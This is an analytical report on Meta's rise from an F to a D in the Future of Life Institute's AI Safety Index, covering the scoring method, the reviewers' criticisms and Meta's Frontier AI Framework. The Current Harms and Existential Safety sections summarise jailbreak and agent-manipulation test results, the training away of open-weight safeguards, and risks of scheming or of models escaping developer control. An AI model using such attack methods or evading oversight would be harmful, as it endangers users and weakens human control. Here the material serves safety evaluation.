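# Meta's rise from F to D in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 AI Safety Index

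## How does the AI Safety Index grade companies, and why did Meta start with an F?

The AI Safety Index is a recurring report card on the safety practices of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the Index, and a panel of outside experts awards the grades. Meta, the owner of Facebook and developer of the Llama models, came last of six companies in the first edition, in December 2024, with an F. In the second edition, in July 2025, it received a D, with 1.06 points on a scale that runs up to 4.3. By July 2026 it had reached a D+, according to FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

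Meta published its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, between the F and the D. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. How much the framework could have raised Meta's grade depends on what the panel looks at and how FLI turns the panel's opinions into numbers.

FLI also does advocacy. Its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the training of large AI models drew some 30,000 signatures, according to TIME's report on the first edition of the Index. The Index relies on publicity instead. In a two-page summary of the second edition, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), FLI argues that competition can push companies to put profit before safety, and that regular expert review improves their incentives.

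### From evidence to letter

The main report on the second edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), sets out the procedure. FLI chose seven companies by the performance of their best models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the Chinese firms Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. It then picked 33 indicators, each an item of evidence on which companies visibly differ, and sorted them into six domains:

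- **Risk Assessment** (six indicators) concerns the tests a company has actually run on its current flagship model. They include dangerous capability evaluations, which check whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
- **Current Harms** (eight) brings together results on public safety benchmarks, resistance to attack, watermarking and privacy.
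- **Safety Frameworks** (four) concerns the published policies. FLI took its evidence here from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates such policies.
- **Existential Safety** (four) covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance & Accountability** (five) takes in lobbying, legal structure and whistleblowing.
- **Information Sharing** (six) ranges from technical disclosure to whether a company's leaders speak openly about extreme risks.

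FLI gathered the evidence between 24 March and 24 June 2025. Most of it was public: research papers, policies, testimony, news reports, and the model cards that companies publish with new releases. On 28 May FLI also emailed the companies 34 questions on matters they seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and outside testing before release, and gave them until 17 June to answer. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI answered, but Meta, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek did not.

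Six reviewers then had until 9 July to grade the companies. They were Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Jessica Newman and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth organisation Encode. Their grading sheets defined each letter in absolute terms, so in principle every company could fail. Reviewers gave each company one letter per domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. FLI fixed no weights among the indicators, so a reviewer could count lobbying more heavily than legal structure. FLI keeps the individual marks confidential.

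An A+ counts as 4.3 points, an A as 4.0, an A- as 3.7, and so on down to 1.3 for a D+, 1.0 for a D, 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Each domain score is the average of the reviewers' marks, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. A company that gains a full point in one domain gains 0.17 overall.

Finally, FLI converts the averages back into letters, and the published scores and grades show that it rounds down. In Existential Safety, Google DeepMind's 0.77 became a D-, while OpenAI's 0.67 became an F, although it is far closer to a D- (0.7) than to an F (0). (DeepSeek's 0.85 in Current Harms is a D- in the detailed results but a D on the scorecard, presumably by mistake.) Because of the rounding, an F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, while a D covers only 1.0 to just under 1.3.

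### The F of December 2024

Meta's first score was near the top of the F range. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) lists its overall score as 0.65, 0.05 short of a D-. xAI had the second-lowest score, 0.75, and received a D-.

| Domain, December 2024 | Meta's score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.50 | D+ |
| Current Harms | 1.18 | D |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.35 | F |
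| Existential Safety Strategy | 0.17 | F |
| Governance & Accountability | 0.80 | D- |
| Transparency & Communication | 0 | F |

(The six scores in fact average 0.67. Either figure is an F.)

Meta did best where it had run tests. Before releasing Llama 3.1 405B, its flagship at the time, it checked whether the model could help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. It also had 62 volunteers from inside the company attempt hacking challenges, first with only the internet and then with the model as well. In another trial, teams of two spent six hours planning a chemical or biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. The reviewers objected that Meta had left out autonomy, persuasion and scheming (the covert pursuit of goals by a model). FLI also noted in its grading sheet that Meta's descriptions of the trials did not mention removing the model's safeguards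 first. This matters because Llama is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, and a malicious user can remove the safeguards.

Under Current Harms, the reviewers also criticised Meta for publishing its model weights. On AIR-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, Llama had a refusal rate of 59 per cent, the lowest of the four models with results, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 93 per cent. But in two tests, Llama resisted jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to get past a model's safeguards, better than OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one of them, Llama had 10 violations and GPT-4o had 67.

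Under Existential Safety Strategy, the reviewers found that Meta aimed to build artificial general intelligence but had neither a plan for its risks nor technical research on them. Under Governance & Accountability, they gave Meta some credit for red-teaming and cybersecurity tests, but judged that its corporate structure did not favour safety. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controlled 61.1 per cent of the shareholder vote. They also said that the release of advanced models had enabled misuse, and the grading sheet cited Chinese researchers who had adapted Llama for military purposes in breach of Meta's terms.

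The zero for Transparency & Communication is harder to explain from the evidence. One indicator in that domain was Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which awards up to 100 points for disclosure about how a company builds and distributes its models. Meta's points add up to 60, more than Anthropic (51), OpenAI (49) or Google (47). The reviewers clearly gave more weight to the other indicators. Meta had lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, and against parts of the European Union's AI Act. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had called fears of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also lobbied, but some of their leaders had publicly acknowledged extreme risks, and the companies received a D- and a D respectively.

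The company survey may also have contributed to Meta's F. In that edition, FLI took one grade step off the Transparency & Communication mark of any company that did not engage with its questions, and Meta had sent links instead of answers. A grade step is usually 0.3 or 0.4 points, and 0.3 points in one domain changes the overall score by 0.05. Meta's overall score was 0.65, exactly 0.05 short of a D-. It is unclear from the published figures whether the deduction lowered Meta's score, since its domain score would also have been 0 if every reviewer had given it an F. Because Meta missed a D- so narrowly, its 0.65 is a better guide to where it stood than the letter grade.

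### The missing safety framework

Meta got an F for Safety Frameworks because it had not published one, although it had promised to. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges that Meta and 15 other organisations had signed. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, committed each signatory to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. Signatories agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model at all.

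The French summit took place in February 2025, so Meta was not yet late with its framework when the first Index came out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI did not, and each scored 0.35. Under FLI's rubric, a framework still in development could earn a D, while an F was for companies with no plan to write one or with a framework that could not prevent unacceptable risks. A score of 0.35 means that at least one reviewer gave some credit for the promise and at least one gave none, so publishing almost any document could have raised it.

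### Meta's response

Meta replied to FLI in 2024 with an email containing five links: two posts on its approach to responsible release, the research paper on Llama 3, a paper on cybersecurity testing, and an essay by Zuckerberg defending open-source AI. Meta did not answer TIME's request for comment on the grade. In the essay, which comes closest to a rebuttal, Zuckerberg argued that open models carry less risk of unintended harm because outsiders can inspect them widely. The reviewers accepted a different benefit, that open release may reduce the concentration of power, but still objected to the risk of misuse. The two sides were largely discussing different dangers. Outside inspection may expose a flaw in a model, but it does little to stop a user from deliberately removing the safeguards.

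### What changed before the second edition

FLI revised the Index between December 2024 and July 2025, and a comparison of Meta's two grades has to allow for that.

| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 (DeepSeek added) |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 |
| Survey questions | 85 | 34 |
| Meta model assessed | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 4 Maverick |

Five of the six reviewers had served before. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh left the panel, and Hadfield-Menell joined. Even a small turnover can affect the scores, because when only four people grade a domain, a new reviewer who marks a full letter higher than a predecessor raises the domain's score by a quarter of a point.

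The domains changed more than their names suggest. Transparency & Communication became Information Sharing and no longer included the Stanford index, on which Meta had done well, or lobbying, on which Meta had done badly. FLI moved lobbying to Governance & Accountability, which shrank from ten indicators to five, three of them on whistleblowing. In Safety Frameworks, reviewers now worked from SaferAI's analysis instead of FLI's own summaries of three documents. FLI also replaced the automatic deduction for ignoring the survey with an ordinary indicator. The number scale and the use of absolute standards stayed the same, so the two overall scores are roughly comparable. Scores for single domains are less comparable, especially for Information Sharing.

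### Limits of the method

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges several weaknesses in its index. The most important for Meta is the reliance on public information. Companies decide what to disclose, and FLI finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing may look the same as one that does not test. A new policy document can also raise a grade before anyone outside knows whether the company follows it. FLI says it cannot independently verify company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the grades in the latest edition as still based largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures.

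FLI also acknowledges that marks may be inconsistent because reviewers are free to weight indicators differently, and that its focus on what companies document may undervalue factors such as safety culture. Meta received a zero for transparency even though it had the best Stanford score of the four companies rated, which shows how much reviewers' weighting can affect a mark.

One can also object to the standards themselves. In the first edition, an A for Transparency & Communication required a company to advocate safety regulation and raise awareness of catastrophic risks. A company whose leaders sincerely thought those risks overblown could not do well in that category, however much it disclosed about its models. FLI can reply that it drew the panel from universities and non-profits to limit conflicts of interest, and that it prints the evidence with links so readers can weigh it differently.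 This answers doubts about the graders well, but it is a weaker answer to doubts about the criteria, because FLI wrote them itself.

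## What did Meta score in July 2025, and what did reviewers fault?

The Future of Life Institute published these scores for Meta on 17 July 2025:

| Domain, Summer 2025 | Meta's score | Grade | Rank of seven | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.00 | D | 4th | Anthropic, 2.50 |
| Current Harms | 1.65 | D+ | 4th | OpenAI, 3.00 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.50 | D+ | joint 3rd | Anthropic, 2.15 |
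| Existential Safety | 0.33 | F | 4th | Anthropic, 1.00 |
| Governance & Accountability | 0.85 | D- | 7th | Anthropic, 3.70 |
| Information Sharing | 1.00 | D | joint 5th | Anthropic, 3.70 |
| **Overall** | **1.06** | **D** | **5th** | Anthropic, 2.64 |

Meta came fifth, behind xAI (1.23) and ahead of Zhipu AI (0.62) and DeepSeek (0.37). It matched or beat xAI in four of the six domains, but xAI led by 1.0 points in Governance & Accountability and by 1.3 in Information Sharing. Meta would have received a D- if it had scored 0.4 points lower in a single domain, which is about the effect of every reviewer grading it one step lower there.

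FLI published a short summary of the reviewers' comments for each domain, along with the grading sheets they worked from, which run to more than sixty pages. The summaries seldom mention Meta by name, so most of the detail about Meta comes from the grading sheets, and the reviewers may or may not have weighed it heavily. In Safety Frameworks, that evidence concerned only the Frontier AI Framework, while in the other five domains it covered Meta's models, research, lobbying and treatment of staff.

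### Risk Assessment

The reviewers found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made meaningful efforts to test whether their models pose large-scale risks. They said Meta and the other three companies lacked basic documentation for critical risks. One reviewer complained that even the leaders' reports seldom explained how a given test relates to a given danger. On the grading sheet, a D in this domain means limited assessments that give low confidence in risk detection.

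The evidence on Meta came mainly from the model card for Llama 4, which Meta released on 5 April 2025. Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces the card with light edits. The card also covers Llama 4 Maverick, the model FLI assessed. Meta used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to test whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help malicious actors plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks. It also identified the capabilities that would let a model automate a cyberattack or make human attackers faster and more skilled. It then built challenges that required those capabilities and ran them on Llama 4 and competing models.

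The card contains no scores for either set of tests and no conclusion, so a reader cannot tell whether Llama 4 failed every hacking challenge or solved half of them. The weapons passage's heading also mentions radiological, nuclear and explosive materials, but the tests described under it cover only chemical and biological weapons.

FLI also noted that Meta reported no tests for scheming or for whether the model could speed up AI research. Meta did not disclose what tools the model had during the tests, how many attempts it got, or whether Meta had tried a version without safeguards. These details matter because small improvements in how testers equip and prompt a model can raise its scores dramatically. In its sheet, FLI therefore asks companies to fine-tune a model (train it further) on the dangerous task itself before testing, especially if they plan to release the weights, since anyone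 who downloads a model like Llama 4 can do the same.

Meta's model card was 14.5 printed pages long, with one page on extreme risks. Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models had 122 pages, 36 of them on extreme risks. Meta reported no outside testing before release, whereas OpenAI named five organisations that had tested its o3 model, including the American and British government institutes. Meta paid outsiders for finding flaws, but only privacy and security flaws, such as ways to extract training data. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak.

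Meta had disclosed more the year before, when it described trials with human volunteers for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 4 Maverick was more capable, scoring 69.8 on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, against 49.0 for the older model, yet Meta published less about its dangers. Meta's score in this domain fell from 1.5 in the first edition to 1.0 in the second. Meta may well have tested Llama 4 more thoroughly than the model card shows. But the panel could also have scored Meta lower. It gave xAI, which had published no model card for Grok 3, a zero, so Meta earned its full point largely for tests whose results nobody outside the company could see.

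### Current Harms

This was Meta's best domain, and its 1.65 fell just short of a C- (1.7). The reviewers again criticised Meta for releasing its model weights, and criticised Zhipu AI and DeepSeek for doing the same. They also credited all three companies for the privacy benefits of releasing weights. A person or hospital that runs Llama on its own computers does not have to send any data to Meta.

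The reviewers had five sets of outside test results:

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.91 | o3, 0.98 | Grok 3, 0.86 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.69 | o3, 0.85 | Grok 3, 0.51 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.60 | Claude 4 Opus and GLM-4, 0.64 | Llama 4 Maverick, 0.60 |
| Gray Swan challenge (attack success, lower is better) | 5.90% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.45% | Llama 4 Maverick, 5.90% |
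| Cisco (attack success, lower is better) | 96% (Llama 3.1 405B) | o1-preview, 26% | DeepSeek R1, 100% |

Llama averaged a respectable 0.91 across the five tests in Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark. It scored 0.93 or more on four of them but only 0.66 on HarmBench, which measures resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.98 on HarmBench and Claude 4 Opus 0.92, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than Llama. On AIR-Bench, Llama's refusal rate was 69 per cent, ten points higher than its predecessor's in the first edition. Llama came last on TrustLLM, but all seven models scored between 0.60 and 0.64, so its rank there means little.

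The Gray Swan challenge, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with the company Gray Swan, tested models as agents that take actions on a user's behalf. Participants tried to manipulate the agents into breaking their rules, for example by leaking confidential information. They succeeded in about one chat in 17 with Llama 4 Maverick, four times the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was the highest, but FLI had figures for only four companies.

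Cisco's researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, tried automated jailbreaks on 50 harmful prompts. The jailbreaks worked on 48 of them (96 per cent) against Llama 3.1 405B. This counts less against Meta because it had since replaced that model. Still, Llama did worse than GPT-4o, also an older model, which failed on 43 prompts. In two tests in the first edition, Llama had resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o.

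All these figures describe models with their safeguards in place. That is the relevant condition for a closed model, since users reach it only through the company's own service. But a determined user can download Llama's weights and train the refusals away, so a high refusal rate protects only against careless or casual users. According to FLI's sheet, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick without tamper-resistant safeguards, which are built to survive such retraining. The panel's complaint about open weights would therefore have applied even if Llama had scored highest on every benchmark.

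Meta's record on the remaining indicators was mixed. It put invisible watermarks in AI-generated images, but only Meta and its partner platforms could detect them, and FLI found no watermark for text. Meta trained its models on users' inputs by default, as did every other company except Anthropic.

### Existential Safety

Meta's 0.33 was an F, but it was the fourth-best score of the seven companies, none of which did better than a D. The lowest mark above an F is worth 0.7, so an average of 0.33 implies that more than half of the reviewers who graded Meta in this domain gave it an F. One reviewer called the domain "deeply disturbing" because the companies expect to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, within the decade, and none has a coherent plan for what to do when it arrives. FLI's summary of the reviewers' comments discusses every company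 by name except Meta.

The grading sheet listed little in Meta's favour. FLI counted the Frontier AI Framework and Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 essay on open-source AI as Meta's strategy, though it described the essay as not specifically about catastrophic risks. On misuse, Zuckerberg argues that if AI is widely available, large actors can hold small malicious ones in check. That might apply to a government defending its networks against a criminal gang, but it does not address this domain's main concern, a system that its own developer cannot control.

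FLI also looked for plans to monitor and restrain a company's own AI systems during internal use, in case a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It found no public plan from Meta. Of the seven companies, only Google DeepMind had even an early sketch of one, and FLI found no such safeguards in use at any of them.

The gap in research was wider. FLI used a list compiled by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch. It covered company publications since 2023 that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks, and included 32 from Anthropic, 28 from Google DeepMind, 12 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta. FLI found none from xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. A count of papers is a crude measure because one important result may be worth more than ten minor ones. Still, six publications in about two and a half years suggests that this research was not a priority for Meta, one of the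 largest technology companies in the world.

FLI found no mentoring or funding by Meta for outside safety researchers, but it acknowledged that Llama's public weights give them the deep access they need to study a frontier model's inner workings. Open release therefore counted against Meta for weakening protection against misuse, and in its favor for helping privacy and independent research.

Hardin (2025) pointed out in FLI's press release for the edition, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, that the scores do not reflect Meta's announcement on superintelligence. Grading ended too early to capture this change in the company's ambitions.

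### Governance & Accountability

Meta finished last in this domain. The reviewers treated lobbying as a significant factor and lowered the grades of Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for opposing major safety legislation: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 1047 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. They also flagged past retaliation at Meta and Google DeepMind against employees who had raised concerns, which they thought could deter others from speaking up.

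According to the grading sheet, Meta lobbied European institutions in 2022 and 2023 against strict duties for general-purpose models and in favor of exempting open-source systems. In 2024 it argued that SB 1047 would require overly broad risk assessments before a model's release. The evidence on the RAISE Act was less direct, since the opposition came from three groups with ties to Meta: Tech:NYC (which Meta co-founded), the AI Alliance, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. In 2025 Meta supported federal rules that would override state AI laws.

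The EU released a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July, the day after grading closed and too late to affect the grades. By the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had signed it. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* (2025) called Meta a "notable holdout".

Three of the domain's five indicators concerned whistleblowing. Meta had published only parts of its policy, including a code of conduct and a reporting line. FLI rated what it could find on 29 points, each from 0 to 10, in five groups:

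| Part of the whistleblowing policy | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and access | 5.1 | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 2.9 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Investigation | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Governance and quality checks | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 0 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| **Average** | **2.44** | **2.44** | **3.56** |

Meta and Anthropic tied for opposite reasons. Meta had the better general system, with full marks for keeping a whistleblower's identity confidential and for acknowledging reports within seven days. But FLI found no AI-specific protections, such as express coverage for an employee who reported that Meta had broken its own safety framework or deceived an outside evaluator. FLI scored missing information as zero, so an unpublished part of the policy may cover some of this.

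FLI listed several disputes in Meta's track record. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, wrote a farewell memo in 2020 about government-backed political manipulation on Facebook in 25 countries. Meta deleted the memo internally and had a copy on Zhang's own website taken down. In 2024 a judge at the US National Labor Relations Board ruled that separation agreements affecting more than 7,000 people in Meta's 2022 layoffs were illegal because their confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses were too broad. In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, published a memoir critical of the company, and Meta obtained an emergency arbitration order under a 2017 non-disparagement clause. Meta said the order did not prevent Wynn-Williams from speaking to Congress.

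These cases concern social media and employment terms, not Llama, and FLI noted that its evidence covered the whole company. They are indirectly relevant to Meta's AI teams, which are part of the same company.

The ranking is hard to defend as a measure of accountability. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI each scored 1.35, half a point more than Meta, although FLI had found no whistleblowing policy at either company and no public record of their lobbying. The most likely explanation is that the reviewers marked companies down more for documented opposition and retaliation than for silence. This approach takes Meta's conduct seriously but also favours companies about which little is known.

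### Information Sharing

Reviewers marked Meta down because its leaders publicly play down extreme risks. They also criticized Meta and xAI for filing no report under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all submitted one. The process introduced a voluntary reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer a long questionnaire on their safety practices, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, publishes the answers.

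As evidence of the leaders' views, the sheet quoted LeCun, who had called worries about existential risk "complete B.S." Zuckerberg was less dismissive. In a 2024 interview he took the danger of bioweapons seriously and worried that an untrustworthy government or company might gain control of very powerful AI, but he classed deception by AI systems among "longer-term theoretical risks". FLI warned that its research for this indicator followed no formal structure and probably favoured statements that had drawn media attention. LeCun's remarks had drawn such attention, so the evidence may have made Meta's leadership look more uniform than it was.

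The rest of the sheet concerned disclosure. Meta did not answer FLI's survey, but neither did Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which both scored at least 3.0 on disclosure, so this omission alone cannot have lowered Meta's score much. Meta published neither a detailed specification of how its models should behave nor the system prompt (the standing instructions that steer a chatbot) for its own hosted service. It had agreed with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. It regularly reported on influence operations across its social platforms, but FLI found no comparable reports on the misuse of its frontier models.

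xAI's higher score of 2.3 is instructive, because it had filed no Hiroshima report either. It had, however, answered the survey and published the system prompts for its Grok chatbot, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had often warned of catastrophe. xAI released the prompts only after Grok had begun bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. The panel gave credit for the openness all the same.

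Stanford researchers later found only a loose link between releasing a model's weights and being transparent about it. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published that December, developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than developers of closed ones, but Meta, which releases its models' weights, was in the bottom half of companies. Weights let outsiders examine what a model does, but they reveal much less about how the company built it, what tests it ran, or what it would do after a serious incident.

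### What FLI told Meta to do

The Future of Life Institute gave each company examples of how it could raise its score "with relatively modest effort". Meta received three:

1. Invest significantly more in technical safety research, especially tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models.
2. Do more risk assessment, and publish the results in upcoming model cards.
3. Publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done.

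Meta could meet the third request by doing little more than releasing a document. The same is true of part of the second, if Meta already had results that it had left out of the Llama 4 card. The first is much harder because Meta would have had to help solve an open research problem. Five companies in the Index had released the weights of at least one model, and FLI found tamper-resistant safeguards at none of them.

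Even if better testing and reporting had raised Meta's Risk Assessment score to Google DeepMind's 1.8, its overall score would have risen by only 0.13, to 1.19, which is still a D. FLI did not ask Meta to stop releasing weights, change its lobbying or have its leaders speak differently about extreme risks, although the reviewers had criticised all three. Its one request to all seven companies was to publish a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling the AGI they intend to build.

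## What did Meta's Frontier AI Framework promise, and does it explain the rise?

The Frontier AI Framework accounts for about half of the rise in Meta's score between December 2024 and July 2025. Without it, Meta would have received a D- instead of a D. In the framework, Meta promised not to release a model that gave significant help with certain cyber, chemical or biological attacks, and to stop developing one that made such an attack possible. Meta's definitions largely determine how firm these promises are.

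### The outcomes Meta set out to prevent

Meta published the framework just before its Seoul deadline. In version 1.1, Meta (2025) applies it to future models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Google DeepMind's framework starts from dangerous capabilities, whereas Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to what a model would have to do to bring them about. It lists six:

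- a fully automated break-in at a large company with good security
- automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them
- widespread economic damage from long-running scams carried out at scale
- the spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill
- the spread of high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known agents, to highly skilled people
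- the development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities by highly skilled people

Meta used four tests to choose these outcomes. Meta had to be able to trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate part of that path. The harm had to be devastating and large in scale. The harm also had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome had to be one that nobody could already achieve, at that scale or cost, with existing tools.

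All six outcomes involve people misusing a model. The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), commended Meta for keeping its Seoul promise but found it strange that the company ignored the catastrophic risks of AI agents when experts expected agents to be a major trend. Meta mentions deception by models only as something that could make test results unreliable. A model that escaped its developer's control would not cross any of Meta's thresholds unless it also helped someone carry out one of the listed attacks.

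For each catastrophic outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, eight in all. A threat scenario is an essential part of the path to the outcome, such as a small group learning to carry out a complex laboratory procedure. Meta reasons that a model cannot bring about the outcome if it cannot make that part possible. Meta gives examples of the capabilities each scenario would require but withholds the detailed steps for security reasons.

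### The three thresholds

| Threshold | Meta's test | Consequence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release | Depends on the release plan |
| High | Significant uplift, but the model does not make any scenario possible | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Core research team |
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |

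Uplift is how much more a model helps someone than existing resources do. Meta counts textbooks, the internet and existing AI models among those resources, so the baseline rises whenever any company releases a more capable model. If criminals can already download a model that writes good attack code, a second one adds little danger. But if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify, and the total risk can grow considerably without any single model providing "significant" uplift.

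The word "uniquely" raises the same problem. The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model would still count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. Meta's glossary says a model reaches the critical threshold if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would reach the threshold, because the scenario could occur with the other. Meta has since dropped the word, and in a newer safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, it considers whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario.

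Meta sets no numerical thresholds for any of this. It argues that the science of evaluation is not yet robust enough to support them, and leaves the judgement to its experts and senior managers.

### One scenario from start to finish

Before training a model, Meta estimates how capable it will be and picks a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', to track it against. If Meta expects the new model to be much more capable than existing leading models, it brings experts together to look for new threats in advance.

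Meta then tests an early version of the model for the capabilities the scenario requires, such as solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. If the model falls short, Meta continues training and keeps monitoring it. If it does well enough, Meta tests whether it can carry out the scenario itself by getting into a fully patched corporate network, moving through it and stealing valuable data without human help, either in a short time or for far less than criminals would pay for the service. Meta says it prepares the model for these tests with the kinds of tools a real attacker might add.

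If the model makes skilled hackers much more effective but cannot complete the break-in alone, it is at the high threshold, and Meta must not release it until further safeguards reduce the risk. A model that adds little to what hackers can already do is at the moderate threshold.

The research or product team reviews the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership team then approves the release or asks for more tests or safeguards. Meta does not name the members of this team or give its board a role. Outside experts may advise but cannot block a release.

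The Center for AI Policy objected that a model must have all the necessary capabilities before it meets the threshold for certain safeguards, so a model that helped with only one important step might not trigger them. This is only partly right, because although Meta looks for the full set before it tests whether a model can carry out a scenario, a model can reach the high threshold by improving performance on key tasks without being able to do everything. The order of testing is more of a weakness, because a model that fails the early tests may never be studied closely enough to show how much it helps with a single step.

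### When development stops

If the model could complete the break-in unaided, Meta promises to pause development and follow four steps:

1. It tries to reduce the risk to moderate.
2. It investigates whether anything else still stands between the scenario and the catastrophic outcome.
3. If something does, it adds the remaining barrier to the framework as a new threat scenario and assesses the model again.
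4. If nothing does, it keeps looking for safeguards and does not develop the model further until it finds adequate ones.

The third step gives Meta a way to end the pause. A model that can break into a network might still be unable to do another task that a catastrophe requires. Meta could then add that task to the framework, lower the model's risk rating to high and resume development. This is logical, since the model really couldn't cause the catastrophe. But it also lets Meta change the threshold after a model has crossed it, and no outsider checks whether the model is really unable to do the added task.

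Meta promises security against hacking and theft during a pause only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". This qualification matters because anyone who stole the weights could keep developing the model after Meta stopped.

### Open-weight release

In the framework, Meta says it intends to keep releasing models openly, and it does not commit to keeping its weights private. In the accompanying announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta called open-sourcing AI "not optional" and essential to American leadership in technology, the economy and national security. Meta also argued for outside inspection much as Zuckerberg had in 2024.

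Inspecting a model with a catastrophic capability helps little once the model is public, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. In principle the framework accounts for this. Meta designs its tests around the planned form of release, so an open model should have to be safe even after someone removes its safeguards. But Meta does not explicitly promise to test models with their safeguards removed, and several of the safeguards it lists, such as filtering misuse and blocking users by location, protect a hosted service much better than a downloaded copy. Meta names better monitoring of open models after release as a subject for further research.

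Meta also weighs benefits against risks for any model below the critical threshold. It admits that both are hard to quantify and that the judgement is partly subjective. Since the framework prohibits releasing high-risk models regardless of their benefits, the benefits should matter mainly for models that Meta has judged moderate-risk.

### How SaferAI rated it

SaferAI rated the framework on 65 criteria. A score of 0 per cent means that a company does not mention a principle, and 100 per cent means exemplary implementation (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) developed the method at SaferAI, adapting the criteria from risk management in other high-risk industries. They later assessed twelve companies, which scored from 8 to 35 per cent.

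The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers these ratings:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 28% | 27% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 26% | 34% | 36% | 31% | 31% |
| Risk treatment | 40% | 36% | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| Risk governance | 48% | 38% | 15% | 16% | 23% |
| **Overall** | **36%** | **34%** | **26%** | **22%** | **19%** |
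| Policy to halt development (one criterion) | 50% | 25% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

Meta came third of five. It had the highest ratings for identifying and analysing risks, and the lowest for governance.

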